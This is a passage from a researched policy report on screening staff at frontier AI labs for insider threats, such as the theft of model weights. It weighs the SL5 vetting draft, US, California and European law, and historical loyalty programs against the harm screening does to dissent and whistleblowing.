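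The same post describes a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorized users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. A lab that vetted only its own employees would not screen people like this contractor's staff.

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, cannot establish how many others like him there are, though some security consultants argued afterward that there must be many. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told Mint, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there."

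### The five levels of the SL5 draft

The most detailed public plan for vetting lab staff comes from the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a nonprofit that includes security engineers from frontier labs. The task force wants labs to be able to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable governments by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the first draft of the plan in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head at Anthropic for contributing, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

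Under the draft, a lab assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and reviews these ratings every year. Everyone fills out what the draft calls a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long form the US government uses for security clearances. The lab checks the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use. The duties and checks become stricter as the sensitivity level rises.

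| Level | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Notice of travel, plus interviews with the employee and with references |
| 5 | Special rules for people with custody of model weights, intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems, and restrictions after they leave |

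The lab would rescreen staff every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, as well as after a worrying event or a move to a more sensitive job. This is more often than the background check for military nuclear posts, which is repeated every five years, but less often than the Department of Energy's yearly reviews.

The intervals differ surprisingly little between the lowest and highest levels. At the hypothetical lab with 5,000 staff, rescreening everyone at least every 18 months would mean more than 3,300 reviews a year. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, about 170 of those reviews would flag a harmless person, often one whose job involves little sensitive access. The lab could reduce that number by rescreening the lower levels much less often.

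Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" because a company cannot, for example, search intelligence files. They leave open whether private vetting could be good enough against a determined government, or whether labs would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to the same standard.

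The task force appears to have developed this point since March. SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, from a web edition of the standard, describes two ways to vet people with unescorted access to the most protected systems. Government investigators could do the vetting, which the task force thinks would give the strongest assurance, or labs could do it themselves using the five levels.

### Whether these steps would reveal a belief

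Suppose a US-born engineer with no foreign contacts, debts or criminal record has come to believe that an AI system deserves to be free. The engineer has told one close friend and begun to think about copying the system's weights out of the lab.

The disclosure form would probably reveal nothing. The government's SF-86 covers membership in groups that use or advocate violence against the government, and the engineer belongs to no such group. The criminal check would find no record. The engineer would have no foreign contacts to report, and the lab would learn nothing useful from notice of a holiday abroad.

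Reference interviews are the most promising check before someone gets access, because an interviewer might reach the friend, or a former colleague who remembers an argument about AI rights. But the interviewer would then learn of an opinion that many harmless people share. The draft also reserves these interviews for levels 4 and 5, although an engineer at a lower level might know enough about training methods to help an outsider, or be able to corrupt training data.

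Monitoring could help later if the engineer began opening files that the job did not require, because an analyst could ask why without knowing anything about the engineer's beliefs. But if copying weights were a normal part of the job, an unauthorized copy might look like ordinary work.

The draft mainly addresses threats from foreign governments, so several of its steps check for foreign ties. Some of its other measures, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive operations on model weights, would work whatever the insider's motive.

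### Government help with vetting

In June 2026 President Trump ordered defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), this help may include sharing intelligence about threats, staging joint mock attacks on AI systems, securing data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting".

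The memorandum's 120-day deadline for officials passed in early October. As of December 2026, no agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership with a lab. This is weak evidence that none exists, because intelligence agencies could help without publicity. Officials could also have met the deadline without vetting anyone, since the memorandum lists vetting only as an example of what a partnership might include.

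Other proposals would involve the government too. In 2025 ClearanceJobs described a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook", which would cover insider threats and the protection of model weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national program that includes personnel security alongside hardware, software and buildings.

Government help would be most useful when officials know something a lab cannot find out. They might recognize an applicant's business partner as a foreign intelligence officer, or know that a foreign recruitment program has approached certain researchers. They would usually know much less about a person whose cause has no foreign sponsor. If that person had already contacted a violent group, the FBI might have a file, but it might not act on it, as in Nidal Hasan's case.

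Government involvement in vetting would also raise a constitutional question. The First Amendment protects speech from the government, not from private employers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Advice is not necessarily coercion, but a lab that depends on government contracts or export licenses might find it hard to ignore an official who advised it to remove someone over a lawful opinion.

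### The export order that shut out foreign staff

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to share its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models with any foreign person. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that this included foreign people inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also ended its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after negotiations with the company.

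US export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign under this rule, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does. Companies that make chips or aircraft have followed the rule for decades. They write plans that state who may see which technology, and apply for a license when an employee needs one.

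The June order was much blunter, applying to British and Canadian engineers as well as Chinese ones, regardless of their conduct, job or years of service. It would also have left in place every ideological insider who was a US citizen. Theodore Hall gave secrets to the Soviet Union and Ana Montes gave them to Cuba because of their beliefs, and both were US citizens.

Nationality has some relevance to espionage, because a foreign government can pressure an employee's relatives or appeal to the employee's loyalty. Mint reports that Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at technology companies a security weakness and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. Even if some do, banning all Chinese nationals would exclude many innocent people for each spy, and it would not address successionism, which spreads easily across borders.

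A ban on foreign staff could also seriously damage the labs. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some are now citizens, so a ban would affect fewer than 70 percent, but those who left could take their knowledge to a competitor overseas.

One export provision on defense technology offers a less sweeping test. It directs certain companies to look for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their officials. Under the provision, nationality alone does not bar access. This is fairer to foreign staff because it examines what a person does, but it cannot detect an ideology that isn't tied to a country.

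### Limits under US and California law

Many frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm. ICRAA allows deep background checks, but the employer must normally tell the person what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

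Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the relevant procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs.

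Lyons has a point that a copy of the report might tell a candidate working for a foreign service what investigators know. But innocent candidates can correct a mistake only if they see the reasons for a refusal. Some people corrected such mistakes after the FBI had refused them access to dangerous pathogens.

ICRAA also restricts labs less than this debate suggests. It has an exception for reports on employees whom the employer already suspects of misconduct, and its main rules cover outside agencies. A lab's own security staff can call references, though they must generally give the person any public records they collect unless the person waives that right. California's wider privacy law gives employees further rights to know what data their employer keeps about them.

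#### Political activity

Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code limit what a lab can do when it discovers employees' political opinions. An employer may not adopt a policy that controls employees' political activities or affiliations, or use the threat of dismissal to make them follow or abandon a political course. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court held that these protections cover support for causes as well as for parties and candidates.

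An employee who campaigns for a pause in AI development, public access to model weights or legal rights for AI systems could probably claim this protection. It is less clear whether the law would have covered Michael Druggan, who said he lost his job at xAI over his posts on AI philosophy. He was arguing about ethics, but a court might see trying to persuade others as support for a cause.

The law does not protect theft or sabotage committed for political reasons. A lab can dismiss a campaigner who leaks confidential files, and it can apply the same access rules to everyone. It takes a greater legal risk if it removes someone from sensitive work because a screener found their name on a petition. In practice, the law most strongly protects people who campaign openly, who are also the easiest to find and probably not the most dangerous.

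#### Religion and other beliefs

Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act and California law both bar most employers from discriminating because of religion. Federal regulations count moral and ethical beliefs as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold religious ones. Purely political or economic opinions generally do not qualify.

The law might protect an employee's deep moral conviction about the worth of AI minds if the employee could show that it played a role in their life similar to religion. Few courts, if any, have considered such a claim. An employer could still act on a threat to copy model weights, because a rule against theft applies to all employees regardless of their beliefs.

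Title VII has an exception for jobs subject to national security requirements imposed by a statute or presidential order. A lab cannot invoke this exception simply by calling a job sensitive. If Congress required clearances for people with access to model weights, the exception might apply to their jobs.

Federal law also bars discrimination based on national origin, and protects citizens, refugees and most permanent residents from being rejected because of their citizenship status. A lab that decided on its own to turn away everyone born in China would probably break the law, though it would be in a much stronger legal position if it were following a valid export order.

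#### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie detector tests to applicants or staff, so a lab could not lawfully copy the screening polygraphs that US intelligence agencies use.

The act allows a private employer to request a test during an investigation into a specific loss, such as the theft of trade secrets. The employee must have had access to what was lost, and the employer must have reasonable grounds to suspect them. Even then, the examiner may not ask about religious beliefs or political opinions, and the employer needs other evidence before dismissing the employee.

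The government is exempt from the general ban on polygraphs and can test the staff of certain defense, energy and intelligence contractors. A lab with the right kind of contract might have some employees who face a polygraph. Labs probably lose little from the ban, because the test would flag so many innocent people.

### Limits in Britain and the European Union

Several frontier labs have offices in London and in EU countries, so a screening program written in San Francisco may be unlawful for some of their staff. Data protection law in the UK and the EU treats political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs as sensitive information, which an employer may collect or use only if it meets one of the conditions listed in the law. An employee's consent is rarely enough, because someone who fears losing their job cannot freely refuse.

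One condition covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. A lab could try to rely on this to consider a researcher's public call for sabotage. The lab would still need a lawful reason for the check and could collect no more than necessary. A file on every employee's views about AI would be very hard to justify under these rules. Criminal records have separate restrictions, and EU countries differ in how much access they give employers.

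Employers in Britain and the EU can lawfully monitor staff if the monitoring is proportionate and staff know about it. Covert monitoring is sometimes allowed when an employer suspects serious wrongdoing. Logging who opened model weights is easier to justify than scanning everyone's messages for signs of belief. In Germany, a works council elected by staff usually has to agree before an employer introduces monitoring software.

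Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religion. In 2009 an appeal tribunal held that a belief in climate change and the moral duty to act on it could qualify. A serious belief that advanced AI endangers humanity might qualify too. Successionism is a harder case, because British law excludes beliefs that are incompatible with human dignity or the basic rights of others. EU law also bars workplace discrimination based on religion or belief, though national courts define belief differently.

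British companies that do sensitive government work already screen workers within the limits of employment law. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) covers pre-vetting checks, monitoring of workers, investigations and discipline. Labs could use it as a model for organizing a program, but following it would not make a discriminatory decision lawful.

### Vetting by access

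These laws favor checks that a lab can connect to a particular job. A lab can much more easily justify interviewing the references of someone who can copy model weights than those of a cook. Just Security argues for graduated vetting. For most staff, a lab would only check immigration status and screen names against government lists. It would also ask people who use unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking about their foreign contacts. The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face the most rigorous checks, repeated while they held the job.

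Graduated vetting exposes fewer innocent people to suspicion, even if each flag is no more likely to be correct, and it leaves investigators more time for each case.

The scheme also requires a lab to know who can do what, and some labs may not. People familiar with OpenAI told reporters that anyone with access to its code can see most projects. If so, the group that needs close vetting includes much of the technical staff. Internal AI tools can widen access further. According to NDTV, prosecutors say that Alfozan used a tool meant for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI would have to restrict access to its code and such tools before it could vet only a small group.

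DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that after Alfozan's arrest, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls would make theft harder and vetting cheaper.

### The case against importing clearances

Some people would go further and put lab staff through the government's clearance system, which has advantages over a program that a lab designs and runs itself. Government investigators have broader access to records than a company does, and applicants who lie to them can be prosecuted. Officials also have written rules for weighing what they find, and people who lose a clearance can usually appeal.

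But the system exists to protect government secrets. A RAND guide to federal vetting explains that applicants need a sponsoring agency and a job that requires classified information. Most lab employees have neither. Congress could change this. Agencies could also award more classified contracts, but that might give companies a reason to take on secret work just to get their staff vetted.

Clearances are also normally limited to US citizens. Requiring them for everyone who trains or tests a frontier model would exclude many people who now do that work. In a separate study of how to govern AI security, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market. A large lab could afford a department to manage clearances, while a start-up with 30 engineers might not be able to hire anyone until the government finished its checks.

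The strongest objection to using clearances to screen for ideological insiders is that clearances were designed for a different danger. Just Security suggests that labs adapt the clearance guidelines for their most sensitive jobs, and lists foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability as factors to weigh. A solvent American who thinks AI should replace humanity could pass on all three, and would probably pass the guideline on allegiance too.

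Letting the government decide who may work at a private lab is also risky. Officials could use the power against critics of their AI policy, or against people from a country that had fallen out of favor. They could also reject harmless researchers out of ordinary caution, because they take more blame for admitting a spy.

A lab could adopt a narrower measure and ask the government to check the few people with custody of model weights against intelligence records and report any specific concern. The lab would still make its own decision. The person would be told as much of the reason as secrecy allowed, and someone independent would review the rest. This would help most with foreign recruitment. To find a homegrown ideological insider, the lab would still depend on the person's conduct and on colleagues willing to speak up.

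## How screening affects dissent and willingness to report problems

Screening for beliefs can make employees less willing to report concerns about a colleague, because they may fear attracting suspicion themselves or ruining a friend's career over an opinion. It can also keep people from reporting other problems, such as a failed safety test.

### Four effects and how to detect them

Screening can reduce dissent even if it removes nobody. The table gives four possible effects and the evidence that would reveal each.

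| Effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Critics lose their jobs or access | Critics lose access more often than colleagues with similar records who did not criticize |
| Staff stay silent | Anonymous surveys find concerns that staff never reported, and find more of them after screening begins |
| People hide illness or doubts | Staff admit more in anonymous surveys than on official forms, or seek treatment less than similar workers whom nobody screens |
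| People never apply | Qualified people say screening put them off, or applications fall more than at similar employers without it |

Institutions usually record only removals, so a low count is weak evidence that a program does little harm. The other three effects could be much larger.

### The federal loyalty program

In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty investigation of everyone entering a civilian job in the executive branch, and made agency heads responsible for removing disloyal current employees. Agencies were to dismiss an employee if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the person disloyal. Evidence could include membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, a group the Attorney General considered subversive.

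According to *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026), the pressure for the program came mainly from Congress, where some members wanted to find more than spies. Senator Alexander Wiley warned of "men of leftist thinking" who were not devoted to private enterprise.

Agency loyalty boards handled 13,086 cases between 1948 and 1953. Agencies cleared 10,116 of these employees and ruled against 210. Another 2,162, more than ten times as many as lost their cases, resigned before a decision, and the remaining cases were still open when officials compiled the figures. Some of those who resigned may have had something to hide, but others probably wanted to avoid the ordeal. Lloyd Garrison, a former head of the National Labor Relations Board, said that even a person who won was "deeply damaged for a long, long time to come".

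The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* estimates that the government screened over five million federal workers from 1947 to 1956, and that about 2,700 of them, or one in 1,850, lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned.

Harry Kopp concludes in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that the loyalty investigations caught no spies. This may be partly because defectors had exposed much of the Soviet network in Washington in 1945, leaving few spies to catch. The program may also have deterred some spies from applying or pushed some to resign. But it does not seem to have been good at recognizing suspects. Its highest board cleared William Remington, a government economist whom others later alleged to be a Soviet spy.

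The best evidence from the time that employees kept quiet comes from two New York University psychologists, Jahoda and Cook (1952). *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* draws on long interviews with 70 federal employees in Washington and 15 university teachers. Several employees advised colleagues to avoid all controversial subjects, and some named atomic energy, religion and equal rights for Black Americans as examples. One man said that a year or two earlier his office had openly debated whether communist China should join the United Nations. If a colleague argued for it now, he said, "I would not believe my ears."

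Some people changed habits that no rule mentioned. One burned old copies of a left-wing magazine he found while moving house. Another took an earlier bus to work because regular passengers on his usual one discussed politics. A third refused an interview because he did not know whether the government approved of the study. When the criteria for suspicion are vague, cautious people avoid anything that officials have not clearly allowed.

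Jahoda and Cook found their interviewees through personal introductions and did not claim they were typical, so the study cannot show how many federal employees behaved this way. The interviews also took place during the Korean War, when people had other reasons to be careful about defending communist countries. But most interviewees thought some kind of security screening was necessary, so their accounts are harder to dismiss as complaints from people who opposed the program from the start.

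### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory during World War II and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear program. In 1949 he and other advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and a three-member board heard the case the following spring.

The board that reviewed J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 found that he was loyal and discreet with secrets but voted two to one against restoring it. The majority was troubled partly by his attitude to the hydrogen bomb, including his lack of enthusiasm after Truman had decided to build it. The Atomic Energy Commission then voted four to one against him. Its majority said it based its decision on his character and his associations with Communists, not on his opinions about the bomb.

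There was real evidence against Oppenheimer. He had admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach from a friend who was sounding out scientists on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the government had known about this for years and had cleared him in 1947. The main change by 1953 was that he had made powerful enemies by opposing the hydrogen bomb. One of them, Lewis Strauss, chaired the commission that judged him.

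Oppenheimer's case shows how hard it can be to prove that an institution removed someone for being a critic. An official who wants to get rid of someone can often find an old lie or a questionable friendship, so the stated reasons may be accurate even when they aren't the real motive. A fairer test is whether the Atomic Energy Commission would have reopened the same file on a scientist who supported the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision to revoke his clearance because the process had been flawed.

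J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing uncovered no espionage, but it ended the government's access to one of its most knowledgeable nuclear advisers, and other scientists could see what had happened to him. Vannevar Bush, who had led US military research during World War II, told the board that the charges could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions.

### West Germany's decree on radicals

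In January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the leaders of the West German states agreed to keep people out of public service if they could not be relied on to defend the democratic constitution. Authorities then routinely asked the domestic intelligence service about applicants. Public service included teachers, postal workers and railway staff, so the checks covered many jobs with no access to secrets.

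Estimates of the number of people checked range from about one million to 3.5 million. The federal government told the International Labour Organization that the checks led to 11,000 formal proceedings, 2,200 disciplinary cases, 1,250 refused applicants and 265 dismissals. *Aufarbeitung und Entschädigung für erlittenes Unrecht durch den sogenannten Radikalenerlass*, a set of Left party parliamentary questions by Korte, Gohlke and colleagues, quotes these figures. If they are complete, officials refused between one in 800 and one in 2,800 of the people they checked. The Left party believes many more cases went unrecorded.

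The decree covered both political extremes, but Korte and colleagues say that in practice it mostly affected people on the left, including peace activists. In Baden-Württemberg, where officials checked more than 600,000 people between 1973 and 1991, joining a demonstration against higher transport fares could raise doubts about an applicant. Jungle World describes a would-be teacher rejected for signing a statement against the screening policy. Rejecting applicants for that reason protects a screening program from criticism by the people who know most about its effects.

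It is hard to say what screening under the decree found, because officials counted a refusal as a success if the applicant belonged to the wrong organization, whether or not the person would have done harm. Meanwhile, an East German spy, Günter Guillaume, was working in Brandt's office. He had spent years posing as a loyal member of Brandt's party, and his arrest in 1974 led to Brandt's resignation as chancellor. Guillaume had joined the chancellery before the decree, but he would probably have passed a check for open radicals anyway.

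Germany's Federal Constitutional Court approved political checks on public servants in May 1975 (Kingreen 2025, *Niemals geht man so ganz*). One judge dissented because the state could hold membership in a party against an applicant even if no court had banned the party. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights held that dismissing Dorothea Vogt, a teacher, over her activity in the German Communist Party violated her freedom of expression and association, but it did not strike down every check on public servants.

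German states had gradually stopped the routine inquiries by 1991, but Hamburg voted in June 2026 to bring them back, taz (2026) reported. The main concern is now the far right. A government that revives such checks against one movement also makes it possible for later governments to use them against another.

### Scientists of Chinese descent after the China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China. Although it was not a screening program, many scientists believed it treated Chinese ancestry as a warning sign.

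The Justice Department's China Initiative had some successes. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aviation technology. But cases against university researchers more often concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions than spying, and several failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

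Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities in the initiative's last months and published the results in 2023. About 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. About 45 percent of those who had received federal grants now avoided applying for them. Many had thought about leaving the country.

These answers are direct evidence that suspicion can drive people away from work they are qualified to do. The reaction was probably less common than the answers suggest, because worried scientists had more reason to respond. The survey also followed two years of hostility toward Asian Americans during the pandemic, and its questions were more about feelings and plans than actions. Still, few respondents had ever been investigated. As with the loyalty program, a small number of cases seems to have influenced a much larger group.

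An AI lab that scrutinized everyone with ties to China more closely could expect a similar reaction, perhaps a stronger one, since its researchers can easily move to a competitor. The effect would be harder to see if the lab screened for beliefs, because nobody keeps statistics on how many applicants worry about AI or want model weights to be public.

### Illness and doubts that people hide

Reliability programs depend on staff to report their own problems, but can also remove them from their jobs for having those problems. Airline pilots face the same conflict because they need a medical certificate to fly. William Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots, and 56 percent said they had avoided some form of healthcare for fear of losing their certificate. For example, some had withheld information from a doctor or sought informal advice instead of making an appointment.

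Pilots who had avoided care may have been more likely to take part in the survey. But even if the true share was half what the survey found, medical certification would be missing many of the problems it is meant to find, and some pilots would be flying with conditions that treatment could have controlled. A nuclear technician or an AI engineer with a sensitive post has much the same incentive to avoid care.

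The US government has tried to reduce this incentive for people with security clearances. Its clearance form no longer asks about all counseling and now asks mainly about court orders, hospital stays and certain serious diagnoses. Officials also tell applicants that seeking treatment can count in their favor. The change is sensible, but people who have heard of a colleague losing a clearance may not believe that assurance.

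Doubts about the work are even easier to hide than an illness. An engineer who wonders whether a project is ethical might want to discuss it with a manager, who could correct a misunderstanding, move the engineer to another team or take the objection seriously. If the conversation could start a security review, the engineer has good reason to say nothing. The lab then loses its best chance to help the engineer before the doubt becomes a decision to act.

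### Critics at AI labs

AI labs have discouraged criticism without formally screening for beliefs. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred employees who signed it from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

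OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released former employees from the terms. The threat to take back equity could have worked without being carried out, since a person who signed and kept quiet gave OpenAI no reason to carry it out, and nobody knows how many warnings it prevented.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges more direct retaliation. In June 2026 he sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting the safety of its Grok chatbot. He claims that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposals and abruptly fired him. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) dates the firing to September 2025, shortly before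 Kim was due to present his concerns to the company's leaders.

These allegations come from one side. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and xAI may have had other reasons to dismiss him. Even if Kim is right about the motive, his case concerns retaliation for complaints, not a security program that mistook him for a threat. Two months before the alleged firing, Michael Druggan had said that he lost his job at xAI over his successionist views. If both accounts are accurate, the company has parted with employees for both too little and too much concern about AI replacing humanity.

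Other critics have left voluntarily. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that an OpenAI researcher had quit over ethical concerns and that an Anthropic researcher had announced his departure. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the companies were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

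Two senior Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that he thought AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their willingness to post under their own names suggests that at least some Anthropic staff do not fear immediate punishment for such views. It is weaker evidence about junior staff, who have less standing and may be easier to replace.

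Many lab employees share the concern. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan describes it as a call for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. The signers may not expect a catastrophe, but they have publicly asked for the means to slow down what their employers are racing to build.

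### Why fear of AI is a poor warning sign

A security team worried about sabotage might treat an employee's belief that the lab's work is catastrophic as a warning sign. This would cast suspicion on much of the profession and single out many of the people a lab hires to prevent disasters, who often took the job because they believe something close to that.

Suppose that 30 percent of harmless employees at the hypothetical lab with 5,000 staff think the lab's work could plausibly end in catastrophe. Two other employees are would-be saboteurs, and each has a 90 percent chance of showing the same belief. Flagging everyone who shows it would catch 1.8 saboteurs on average, along with about 1,500 innocent people, so about one in 830 people flagged would be a saboteur. The indicator would also miss insiders with other causes, such as successionists, who may be optimistic about where AI is heading.

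Coxon and Kim made their concerns known, whereas a saboteur would have reason to hide them. One gave up his access and publicly explained why, and the other took his complaint to court.

If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, screening would also disproportionately flag people who run important safety work. Removing them, or keeping them away from the most capable models, might prevent an act of sabotage, but it could also leave the remaining staff less able to find dangerous behavior in the models.

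Worried employees are useful partly because they look for problems that others would rather not find. They can also see things that outsiders cannot, such as test results for an unreleased model or pressure to shorten an evaluation. Government evaluators and outside researchers can find some of the same problems, but they usually see only what a company shows them. Some warnings from staff will be mistaken or exaggerated, and a lab has to judge each one on its evidence, which it can do only if staff report their concerns.

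Security teams would do less damage if they looked for something narrower than predictions of disaster, such as an employee saying that sabotage would be justified or asking how to disable a safeguard without leaving a record. Most people who say such things will never act, but asking about these statements will disturb far fewer people than investigating pessimism.

### Whether safeguards limit the damage

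Defenders of screening can reply that these harms come from badly designed programs. They would limit the criteria to conduct and specific threats, allow appeals, require independent review of each removal, and protect staff who report problems. The federal loyalty program lends this view some support, because it developed several of these safeguards.

The Loyalty Review Board told agencies not to ask about irrelevant matters such as religion, and to give less weight to witnesses who refused to appear. It also treated its rulings as binding, although Truman's order had called them advisory. By 1953 the board had decided 415 cases and found for the employee in 181, or 44 percent. Many people would have lost their jobs without it. Handler notes that the board also reopened some cases that agencies had decided in the employee's favor, so the 44 percent figure is only a rough guide to how often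 appeals succeeded.

The safeguards lasted only as long as they had political support. Members of Congress took the low number of dismissals as proof that the board was too lenient. In 1951 its new chairman, Hiram Bingham, persuaded Truman to lower the standard for dismissal from reasonable grounds for believing someone disloyal to "reasonable doubt" about their loyalty. Two years later President Eisenhower abolished the board and left the final decision on dismissals to agency heads. After an act of sabotage, an AI lab could face similar pressure from executives or officials asking why so few people had failed its screening.

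Good rules may also do little to reassure staff. Most of the people Jahoda and Cook describe thought that a program limited to finding spies would not threaten loyal employees, but these people did not separate the official program from congressional hearings, newspaper accusations and blacklists in private industry. An employee who has watched a company punish a critic may not trust its security team even if the team has a better written policy.

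#### Reprisals through security clearances

An employer who wants to punish someone for a complaint can question whether they are trustworthy enough to hold a security clearance, instead of dismissing them for the complaint. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. An employee who lost a clearance after exposing wrongdoing could therefore have trouble getting anyone outside the agency to examine whether the decision was retaliation.

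Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, publicly criticized delays in sending blast-resistant vehicles to troops in Iraq. The Corps later suspended his clearance and put him on leave, citing security violations. He eventually returned to work after the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, intervened in 2011. His case shows that independent review can help, but it took years and required a well-documented complaint that had attracted national attention, which most people in clearance disputes don't have.

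In 2012, President Obama barred agencies from retaliating against whistleblowers through their security clearances, and Congress later put a similar ban into law. Employees can ask a panel of inspectors general to review how an agency handled their complaint, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, and the head of the agency decides whether to accept it. A lab that copied this arrangement would leave the final decision to the executives whom the employee might have criticized.

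#### Whistleblower law for AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier model developers who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities, or to certain people within the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who reports a problem informed about the investigation.

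If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This is much stronger protection than Oppenheimer or Gayl had. It should make a lab hesitate to call a critic a security risk without good records to support the claim.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer who maintains servers and notices something dangerous, may not be covered. Other California law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected lawbreaking, which may be why Kim, who lost his job before SB 53 took effect, stresses in his lawsuit that xAI's conduct would lead to unlawful acts. That protection is less useful to employees who report a practice that is dangerous but legal.

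SB 53 also does not protect a general public warning like Coxon's. His statement that the whole industry was behaving irresponsibly was not a report to an authority and did not identify a specific danger of the kind the law describes. Researchers who believe that the main danger is the overall pace of development therefore have the weakest protection when they speak about that danger.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports about security weaknesses, and prevent companies from making staff waive these rights by contract. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have become law.

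Without waiting for Congress, labs could keep safety complaints out of the files that security staff use to judge a person's reliability. Someone outside the person's chain of command could review every removal of access that follows a complaint and compare it with how the lab treated colleagues who did the same thing but had not complained. The lab could also survey staff anonymously each year about problems they had noticed but not reported. A rise in that number after a new screening rule would suggest that the rule was discouraging people from reporting problems.

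## Limiting what one trusted person can do

A lab can protect its most dangerous systems by making sure that no employee can do great harm alone, which doesn't require judging anyone's beliefs. It can give fewer people access, divide sensitive tasks, require two people for the riskiest acts and keep records that someone else reviews. These limits apply equally to successionists, thieves and loyal employees.

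### Fewer people, divided duties and reviewed records

Someone without access to a model's weights cannot copy them, whatever they think about AI. At the hypothetical lab, limiting access to 100 of the 5,000 staff would probably exclude both insiders, unless they had sought out jobs that come with access. But the people who keep their access can do as much harm as before.

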